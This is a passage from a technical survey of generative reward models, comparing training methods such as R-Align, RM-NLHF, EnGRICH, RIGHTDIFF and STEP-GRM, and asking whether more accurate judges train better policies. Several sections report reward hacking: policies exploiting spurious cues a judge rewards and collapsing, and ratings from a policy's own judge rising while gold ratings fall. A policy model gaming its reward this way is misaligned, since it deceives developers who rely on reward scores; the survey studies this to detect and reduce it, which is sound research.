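The system still reasons far more often than necessary. A fast verdict uses almost no tokens, so the token savings suggest that the model skips reasoning on roughly a quarter of pairs, or somewhat more if those pairs would have needed shorter reasoning than the rest. The fast verdict alone is right on 77.6% of pairs, so a system that reasoned only when the fast verdict was wrong could skip reasoning on about three times as many.

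A confident fast verdict can also be wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* observes that scalar models do better on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and generative models do better on its Hard ones. A judge that relies on style will do well on Easy pairs, where the correct response also looks better, but on Hard pairs it may be confident in the wrong answer and never start to reason. This seems to have been rare, since combining the two modes lowered the RM-Bench score by only 0.3 points.

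Training the judge to give fast verdicts also improved its slow ones. Without that training, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 83.4 on RM-Bench after reinforcement learning, instead of 88.2. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 55.1 on JudgeBench instead of 69.4, partly because it often failed to reach a verdict.

With written reasoning, F/S-RM leads the Skywork model by only 1.1 points on average, and the entire lead comes from RM-Bench. The Skywork model relies instead on 26 million curated pairs, more than a thousand times as many examples as F/S-RM had. A developer without that much preference data can make up much of the difference with inference compute, but must spend that compute every time the judge is used.

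## R-Align and correct verdicts given for wrong reasons

The reasoning training for DeepSeek-GRM, RRM, RM-R1 and F/S-RM used an outcome reward, which gave full credit for a correct verdict even when the critique behind it was false or irrelevant.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that this problem is much worse for judges than for models that solve math problems. A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time even if it guesses, while a flawed derivation rarely produces the right number. On competition math problems, the models in its tests almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. On preference pairs from HelpSteer3, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1.

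Guessing alone would do little damage. If a sound critique always leads to the right verdict, its average reward is 1, while a guess averages 0.5, so training still favors the sound critique. Shortcuts are more dangerous. A judge that always prefers the response with bullet points might be right on 80% of the training pairs, for an average reward of 0.8, and this rule is much easier to learn than checking facts.

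### Spurious correctness and fidelity

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls a correct verdict with an unsound critique "spuriously correct". In its example, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. Response A sympathizes and offers steps for recovering in a bulleted list. Response B lectures the user about the amygdala. The judge correctly picks A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan.

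Detecting such cases requires a reference critique for each pair and a language model as grader. The grader extracts the decisive reasons from the reference, checks whether the judge's critique explicitly names them, and accepts or rejects the critique. It rejects vague statements such as "A is more detailed".

Suppose a judge reaches $C$ correct verdicts on $N$ pairs, and the grader rejects the critiques behind $B$ of them. Then

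$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{spurious rate} = \frac{B}{C}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{C - B}{N}.$$

For example, a judge might pick the right response in 75 of 100 pairs but have its critique rejected in 30 of those 75. Its label accuracy is then 75%, its spurious rate is $30/75 = 40\%$, and its fidelity score is 45%.

### The policy trained with RRM-32B

The team compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, a general model without special training as a judge. They had almost the same label accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM's spurious rate was much higher:

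| Benchmark | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious rate, RRM-32B | Spurious rate, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| RewardBench 2, pairwise | 88.5 | 87.9 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 65.1 | 65.2 | 62.4 | 36.9 |

They then trained a policy with each judge, starting from Qwen3-8B. The policy earned 1 when the judge preferred its response to a fixed response from another model, and −1 otherwise. Responses far longer than the fixed one automatically earned −1, which limited what the policy could gain by padding. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

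Lai and colleagues conclude that the second policy learned to exploit the spurious cues that RRM rewards. RRM's results on HelpSteer3 fit this explanation. Its fidelity was only 30.6%, but if accepted critiques always lead to the right verdict, it was still right on 64% of the remaining pairs, which is better than guessing. It may have used a cue that tracks the label, and a policy can learn to produce such a cue. But RRM may also have reached those verdicts through sound reasoning that didn't appear in its critiques.

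This comparison covers only two judges, which differ in size, base model and training. The base model may explain some of RRM's high spurious rate. On HelpSteer3, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 had a spurious rate of 50.7% when built on the same kind of reasoning model as RRM, and 32.9% when built on Qwen2.5 Instruct.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

R-Align changes the training reward so that a judgment earns 1 only if the verdict is correct and the grader accepts the critique, and 0 otherwise. The team trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B this way, and a second pair on the same data with an outcome reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques but would have cost too much as a grader during training, so the team used the open model GPT-OSS-120B for grading.

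The table shows the results on HelpSteer3. The last column is the average score a Qwen3-8B policy got on eight tests after being trained with each judge. Before training, the policy scored 53.9.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Spurious rate | Fidelity | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
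| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The outcome reward made the 14-billion-parameter judge more accurate but its critiques worse. This side effect was weaker in the smaller judge, which hardly changed on HelpSteer3 and whose spurious rate rose by only one or two points on the other benchmarks. R-Align lowered the spurious rate at both sizes without reducing accuracy.

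Policies trained with R-Align judges averaged about two points more than those trained with outcome-only judges. The clearest gains came on tests of open-ended requests. With the 14-billion-parameter judges, the score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 55.9 to 60.2. But on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, the policy scored 32.0 before training, 30.3 with the smaller outcome-only judge and 26.9 with the smaller R-Align judge. All six policies also did worse on the 2025 AIME math competition after training, though the R-Align policies declined less than the outcome-only ones.

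### A correlation across seven judges

To find out which benchmark measure predicts how well a policy will turn out, Lai and colleagues computed its correlation with the policies' average scores:

| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| Fidelity | 0.947 | 0.924 | 0.963 |

The difference rests on only about seven judges, apparently the six in the previous table and RRM-32B. Their label accuracies on HelpSteer3 all lie between 72.9% and 76.3%, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect.

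RRM-32B accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the published scores give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. If the two R-Align judges are also removed, the correlations are 0.92 for label accuracy and 0.42 for fidelity. The four remaining judges are far too few to show that label accuracy is the better predictor, but the case for fidelity depends on one collapsed policy and on two judges that the team had trained to score well on fidelity. One of the four, the outcome-only 14-billion-parameter judge, had lower fidelity than its untrained version and still trained a slightly better policy.

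The correlations imply that the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 55, roughly where it started. If that figure comes from the end of training, the collapse erased the policy's gains but left it no worse overall than before training.

### A judge that grades itself

Gemini 3 Pro had three roles in the benchmark. It wrote the reference critiques, graded all the judges against them, and was itself one of the judges. It had the lowest spurious rate on every benchmark:

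| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |

A model that writes both the reference and the critique tends to mention the same points in both, whether or not they are the right ones. On PPE, Gemini 3 Pro chose the labeled response only 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B, yet the grader accepted nearly all the critiques behind its correct verdicts.

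The references for HelpSteer3 are the most reliable, because Gemini compiled them from human annotators' comments. For the other two benchmarks, Gemini received only the label and had to explain why the labeled response was better. Its instructions were to justify the label by tone, brevity or formatting if it found no important difference. A reference can therefore contain the kind of superficial reason that the measure is supposed to detect. This is a particular problem on PPE, where always picking the longer response matches about 60% of the votes.

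The team compared Gemini's grades with human grades on 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques from HelpSteer3. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90. If 60% of those critiques were sound and counted as the positive cases, a grader that accepted everything would have scored 0.75, so Gemini did distinguish sound critiques from unsound ones. But the check covered only one judge, and it tested only whether Gemini applied the references correctly. It could not detect wrong references or a preference for Gemini's own critiques.

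GPT-OSS-120B, the grader used in training, has a similar problem. Its F1 agreement with Gemini on RewardBench 2 was 0.91, but a grader that accepted every critique would have scored 0.89, because about 80% of the critiques behind Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts were acceptable.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid reasons and that a strict grader might reject a good one. But they argue that the decisive reasons must be fairly objective, because strong models from other developers also have low rates of spurious correctness. This is a fair point about the strongest models. Their claim that reasoning before the verdict reduces spurious correctness has weaker support. It holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate by two to five points on each benchmark.

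The rates also depend heavily on the grading method. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a spurious rate of 12% on HelpSteer3 in this study and 26% in the first study in this section. Rates are therefore worth comparing only when they were measured with the same references and grader.

### Measuring reasons against human comments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more independent evidence in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, and kept pairs with three to seven reasons. Each judge lists its five most important reasons, and a language model matches them to the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a broad statement can't count several times. The judge's rationale consistency is the share of human reasons it recovers.

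In one pair, the user wanted ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a mention of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the annotators preferred. o3's rationale included the facts that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the game's name, and it matched three of the annotators' four reasons. o3-mini's rationale listed emojis and clear labels as strengths and matched none of the four. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

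Gemini 3 Pro was also among the strongest models on this test, along with GPT-5 and o3, so its lead in R-Align's benchmark is not just a result of grading itself. Scores agreed almost perfectly whether Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching ($R^2 = 0.983$), probably because matching two lists is easier than judging a critique from scratch. Even the best judges recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, but two people explaining the same choice would not list identical reasons either.

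The team also used these human reasons in training. The reward is the outcome reward multiplied by average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons, and the first and third of the judge's three reasons match. The average precision is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3}\right) \approx 0.42.$$

If the second and third had matched instead, it would be 0.29. A judge trained this way scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points above an outcome-only judge. Its rationale consistency was 37%, compared with 25% after outcome-only training.

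### RM-NLHF and similarity to human critiques

RM-NLHF, the method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also rewards agreement with human comments. Its developers first tested several graders on 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. GPT-5 mini judged 24 of them correctly without a reference, which is no better than chance, and 42 when it compared each critique's main arguments with those of a human critique. The human reference therefore made GPT-5 mini usable as a grader, although it still misjudged one critique in seven.

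In training, a wrong verdict gets a reward of 0 and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments are similar enough to the human ones. Few datasets contain human critiques, so the team trained a scalar model to predict the reward for all the other pairs. They have to keep training this model alongside the judge, because the judge's critiques change during training and an older version of the model becomes less accurate. Giving the bonus only for pairs with human critiques worked worse than using outcome rewards for every pair.

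The paper overstates the improvement from rewarding critiques. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, it gives an average of 64.8 with the bonus and 61.6 without it. The 61.6 average covers seven benchmarks, but the 64.8 average leaves out the one with the second-lowest score. Over all seven, the average with the bonus is 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

The judges differed more when they had to select code. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the policy solved 77.1% with a single attempt. When the outcome-only judge chose the best of two, four and eight attempts, the result fell to 76.3%, 75.8% and 75.0%. When RM-NLHF chose, the results were 77.0%, 81.0% and 86.0%. One would expect the outcome-only judge's decline from a judge that relies on a misleading cue, but a drop of two points on so small a test could be chance.

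The team then trained two policies with reinforcement learning, one with each judge, and compared their answers on Arena-Hard v2. Averaged across the language models that picked the winners, the RM-NLHF policy won 52% of the comparisons and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter. The margin ranged from 58–34 with Gemini 3 Pro to 47–42 with Kimi K2.5.

### EnGRICH and a score for each keypoint

RM-NLHF compares each critique with a human one and reduces the result to one number. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, keeps more detail. One model lists the keypoints that a good critique of the pair should cover, and another marks each as matched, missing or incorrect. Both models learn from human critiques. They run only while the judge is being trained, so the finished judge doesn't need them.

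With $m$ matched keypoints, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$\text{keypoint F1} = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Suppose there are five keypoints for the two answers about dogs and chocolate. The judge's critique covers three correctly, leaves out the advice to call a vet, and wrongly describes response B as accurate. The score is $6/(6 + 1 + 2) \approx 0.67$. If the critique had left out both points, the score would be $6/8 = 0.75$, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. As with RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct.

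EnGRICH also addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gets no training signal from a pair when every sampled verdict is wrong. EnGRICH then gives the judge one of its failed critiques, along with the keypoints and their marks but not the label, and has it try again. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgment replaces the failed one. The keypoints can still reveal which response is better, for example when one of them is that response B's central claim is false.

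The paper includes the most useful comparison of these methods, because it trains all of them from the same base models. The data consist of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Outcome reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
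| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this test, neither earlier method clearly beats an outcome-only reward. Rationale consistency could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, yet it roughly matched outcome-only training on all 60,000, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it first appears. EnGRICH's developers also ran the rival methods themselves and had more reason to tune their own.

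Even so, the comparison suggests that how critiques are supervised matters more than whether they are supervised at all. Without the keypoint reward, EnGRICH's average with Gemma fell from 70.3 to 68.2, and its spurious rate rose from 17% to 26%. When the keypoint writer stopped learning after its initial training, the average fell to 66.7, below the outcome-only judge's average.

The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each Gemma judge, and the results followed the same pattern. On IFEval, the policy scored 84.8 before training, 83.7 with the outcome-only judge, 84.1 with RM-NLHF and 87.1 with EnGRICH. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 15.2, 19.2, 19.7 and 21.4, in the same order. RM-NLHF's advantage over outcome-only training was small here, though its own paper reported a large one.

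### RIGHTDIFF and its proprietary rivals

RIGHTDIFF, which lists the differences between two responses before it writes a rubric, receives a reward for finding the differences that matter. A larger Qwen model produced the reference evidence for its training. If $K$ is the number of reference items and $s_k$ measures how well the judge's claims match item $k$, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k.$$

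A correct verdict that fully matches two of four items and half-matches a third earns $2.5/4 = 0.625$. Each claim can match only one item, and only the first $K$ claims count. Without that limit, the judge learned to list 8.1 claimed differences per pair instead of 3.3, which raised the chance that some would match.

Chen, Huang and colleagues compared this reward with outcome-only training from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from example judgments:

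| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Spurious rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then RIGHTDIFF's reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Outcome-only training improved results on the easier benchmark but worsened them on RM-Bench, where style often favors the wrong response. We would expect this if the judge had learned to rely more on shortcuts. RIGHTDIFF's very low spurious rate is weaker evidence, because a language model wrote the references in the same format that the judge was trained to match.

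The paper also claims that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models and leading proprietary judges. RIGHTDIFF averages 81.1 over the two benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the better of the two proprietary judges in the paper's table. The other is Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, and both were about two years old when the paper appeared. In the March 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash averages 94.6 on the same benchmarks.

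The claim about open models is also wrong. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 92.8 on RM-Bench, almost 17 points more than RIGHTDIFF. *EnGRICH* lists three open generative judges that also score higher than RIGHTDIFF, including CE-RM-4B, which gets 79.5 at half RIGHTDIFF's size. RIGHTDIFF's useful result is its improvement over its own outcome-only version, and the comparison with proprietary judges doesn't strengthen that result.

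### STEP-GRM and verdicts on single criteria

A critique can name the right criteria and still apply them wrongly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as RIGHTDIFF, trains a judge called STEP-GRM both to choose the right criteria and to apply them correctly. The judge writes a rubric, gives a verdict on each criterion and then chooses a response.

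A separate 4-billion-parameter model, the probe, checks the judge's verdict on each criterion. It receives the two responses and one criterion at a time, but not the judge's final choice. Suppose the judge prefers response A and marks A as the winner on all four of its criteria, while the probe marks two wins for A, one for B and one tie. The judge then gets half the available credit for its criteria. To improve the rubrics, training also favors the parts of a judgment that become more probable when the judge is given a good reference rubric.

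On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised the accuracy of final verdicts from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered the accuracy of verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. STEP-GRM reached 76.7% on final verdicts and 65.8% on individual criteria. R-Align and RIGHTDIFF report the same side effect of outcome-only training. However, the two papers led by Chen use the same data sources and base models, so they count as little more than one replication.

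STEP-GRM's results conflict with RIGHTDIFF's on how to combine the two kinds of reward. When RIGHTDIFF added the evidence reward to the outcome reward instead of multiplying them, its RM-Bench score dropped from 76.1 to 74.0. RIGHTDIFF attributes the drop to good-sounding comments earning credit even when the verdict was wrong. STEP-GRM adds its rewards, so a wrong verdict can still earn credit for its criteria, yet it averages 81.5 on RewardBench and RM-Bench, slightly above RIGHTDIFF's 81.1. An independent probe may make multiplication unnecessary, because the judge can't earn that credit just by writing reasons that support its choice.

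Both teams also used their judges to label preference pairs for training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The policy averaged 40.3 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval before training, 48.7 after training with labels from RIGHTDIFF and 48.8 with labels from STEP-GRM. It averaged 47.1 with labels from a Skywork reward model, which writes no critiques.

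## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

R-Align found that the soundness of a judge's reasons predicted policy quality better than label accuracy did, but the result depended heavily on one judge, RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, tests more combinations of judge and policy. It trains judges of five sizes, uses them to train policies of four sizes, and rates each policy throughout its training.

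### The creative-writing experiment

The policies write short stories, a task where no program can check the result. Every model comes from the Qwen3 family. The experiment has three stages:

1. **The gold evaluator.** The team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, with the higher-voted story in each pair as the better one. It agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and takes the place of human readers in the rest of the experiment.
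2. **The judges.** The gold evaluator relabeled about 22,000 other pairs of human-written stories. The team used its labels to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to name the better story at once. Thinking judges learned with GRPO to reason first.
3. **The policies.** The team trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using online direct preference optimization (online DPO). The current policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the policy learns to favor the winner. If the two verdicts conflict, the system drops the pair.

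Unlike ordinary DPO, which uses a fixed set of preference pairs, online DPO produces new pairs as the policy changes. Its judge therefore has to evaluate stories that may look less and less like the human-written ones it was trained on.

The team saved stories from the policy every ten steps and used the gold evaluator's comparisons to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. A 100-point lead means the gold evaluator should prefer the higher-rated policy's story 64% of the time. The paper has several sets of comparisons, and ratings are comparable only within the same set.

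### Trained and untrained judges

Training the judge led to a much better policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, the policy's rating peaked at 961 if the judge was trained and 476 if it wasn't. That gap implies that the first policy would beat the second about 94% of the time. With thinking judges, the peaks were 803 with training and 542 without.

The gold rating of the policy with the trained thinking judge peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, so the final version would lose to the earlier one about 85% of the time. Over the same steps, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in 2022.

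At step 450, the policy with the untrained thinking judge was behind, 414 to 577, but at step 460 it was ahead, 542 to 501. Scores swing so much between neighboring measurements that the final order is weak evidence of which policy is better, though the fall from 803 is larger than these swings.

### The most accurate judge was not always the best trainer

If label accuracy decided how well a judge trains a policy, the thinking judges, which were more accurate at every size, should have produced the better policies. In seven of eight combinations, they produced worse ones:

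| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only judge's lead in peak rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. The intervals account only for the sampling of comparisons. Each row is based on one training run per judge, so chance differences between runs could be larger than the intervals indicate.

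The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training a policy.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using a single 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, saved at different points of its training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate one from step 300. This single reversal between neighboring versions shows that the most accurate version can be the wrong choice, but not how often that happens.

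One possible reason is that label accuracy counts a judge's errors without regard to which pairs they fall on. Let $\Delta$ measure how strongly the policy favors the better story of a pair, relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ with the correct label and $-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ with the wrong one, where $\beta$ is a constant. The wrong label changes the gradient by

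$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big] - \nabla\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big] = \beta\,\nabla\Delta,$$

which differs from pair to pair. Scattered mistakes partly cancel, but a judge that always overrates stories with a twist ending keeps pushing the policy the same way. The team offers the formula as a possible explanation and did not measure these gradients.

A high rating also didn't guarantee variety. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. An evaluator that compares one pair of stories at a time can't detect this repetition.

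### How ratings grew with model size

To summarize the effect of size, the team averaged each run's five highest ratings and fitted a formula to the results. For answer-only judges, it is

$$\text{rating} \approx b + 176\,\log_2 P + 136\,\log_2 R,$$

where $P$ is the size of the policy, $R$ is the size of the judge and $b$ is a constant. Doubling the policy therefore adds about 176 points, and doubling the judge adds about 136. For thinking judges, the gains are 119 and 116.

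The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients, counting those for thinking judges, and was fitted to only 16 data points. Individual results did not improve steadily with judge size. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, moving from a 4- to an 8-billion-parameter answer-only judge raised the average by only 46, from 1,467 to 1,513, while moving to 14 billion parameters added another 117. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did better than the 14-billion-parameter one, 1,488 to 1,437. The team never varied policy size and judge size together, so the data don't establish whether a larger policy needs a larger judge.

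Using a judge larger than the policy can help. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 1,630 when trained with the largest answer-only judge, close to the 1,645 scored by an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. A developer who needs a small policy can therefore partly make up for its size by using a large judge, which is needed only during training.

Larger policies also peaked sooner under the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the team did not establish this. Across all eight combinations, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with thinking judges, and 60 with answer-only judges.

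The constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss controls how closely the policy stays to its reference. In a separate series of runs with an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. In these runs, holding the policy tightly to its reference prevented more improvement than reward hacking did.

### Doubts about the evaluator and gaps in the records

The gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation. It may share biases unrelated to writing quality with the answer-only judges, which would inflate its scores for policies trained with those judges.

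The team checked this with a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which compared stories from the peak versions of the policies. The answer-only side won 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 (63%) with 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 overall. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82%, both above the 95% intervals for the second judge's results. The second judge's comparisons therefore show a much smaller advantage, and possibly none with the 4-billion-parameter judges. No people rated the stories.

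The team also acknowledges that it reconstructed parts of the study from incomplete records:

- It could not recover the full settings of every run. The original description gives a limit of 2,048 tokens per story, while a surviving script has 1,500.
- The plot for the judge saved at different points shows smoothed curves, and its accuracies come from a written account made at the time.
- The stored values for the policy's KL divergence from its reference had also gone through smoothing in at least one experiment. Some are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.
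- The records don't link individual verdicts to individual stories, so the team could not reliably measure how often a judge agreed with the gold evaluator during policy training.

The last gap matters most for explaining why the thinking judges trained worse policies. If their agreement with the gold evaluator had dropped faster as the stories changed, that would have explained it, but the surviving ratings show only that the policies scored lower.

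### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N sampling, they generated 16 responses to each prompt with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, and had each of 113 reward models pick the best one. Across seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and instruction following, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

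They then trained the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before training. A matched reward model, in the table below, is one built on a Tulu model and trained on data that included the Tulu preference data, the source of the PPO prompts:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
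|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine good matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, yet their policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. In the published scores for these nine, benchmark accuracy correlates at about 0.72 with best-of-16 performance and −0.25 with PPO performance. Differences this small between policies are probably noise, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Results from the weak reward models, some of which the team deliberately trained on reversed labels, show that very low accuracy does harm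 a policy.

The range may be narrow partly because of how the team measured it. Training the same Tulu model with DPO on the preference data gave 60.3, so these tests may leave little room for a better reward model to help. The team also reported the best version of each policy across several training settings, which would hide a decline like the one from 803 to 501 in the creative-writing study.

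The two uses also put different demands on a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy stays fixed, and the user gets a bad response whenever the reward model ranks one first. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from many scores, so scattered errors can average out and a mediocre reward model can still improve the policy.

### Matching the reward model to the policy

The effect in the last row of the table is much larger than any difference among the good matched models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them barely improved on the starting score of 54.1. Two of these reward models were trained on the same combined data as the top matched models. The gap remained when the team repeated the policy training with a weaker penalty for drift.

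Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to cause the problem. The reward models judged Tulu's responses reasonably well in best-of-16, where Tulu wrote the candidates. The problem must have come from the size of the scores they gave or from how they judged the policy once it began to change.

Malik's team did not identify the cause, but another of its experiments suggests a possible one. Reward models ranked responses from the model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same responses. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore reward a Tulu policy for habits of Llama Instruct that don't improve its answers.

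The team recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's data and training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, rather than using the high-scoring model itself. The evidence comes from one starting policy, and nobody tested the reverse case of a Llama Instruct policy with a Tulu reward model. A mismatch in lineage between policy and reward model could also have contributed to the collapse in R-Align's comparison, where RRM-32B was apparently the only judge not built directly on Qwen3.

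Another accuracy benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, and the Llama-based reward models scored highly on all of these benchmarks.

### Why accuracy predicted better on PPE

Frick and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about accuracy. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had Chatbot Arena users rate the results. Llama generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The team ran standard DPO on these fixed pairs.

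Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes. The trained policies scored between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the untrained model. Four of the nine scored slightly below that, including the ones trained with NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model and with both Skywork models. The reward models were chosen for their popularity and high scores on the original RewardBench, but those scores correlated negatively with the policies' final ratings.

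Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the final ratings better than any other measure Frick and colleagues computed from those votes. The benchmark's overall correlation with the ratings was 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model's accuracy on its weaker kinds of prompts was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

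The training method may explain much of the difference from RewardBench 2. This experiment used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed policy. This is best-of-N sampling, the use where accuracy matters most. The reward models did not score new responses as the policy changed, so training could not search for their errors. DPO also uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size.

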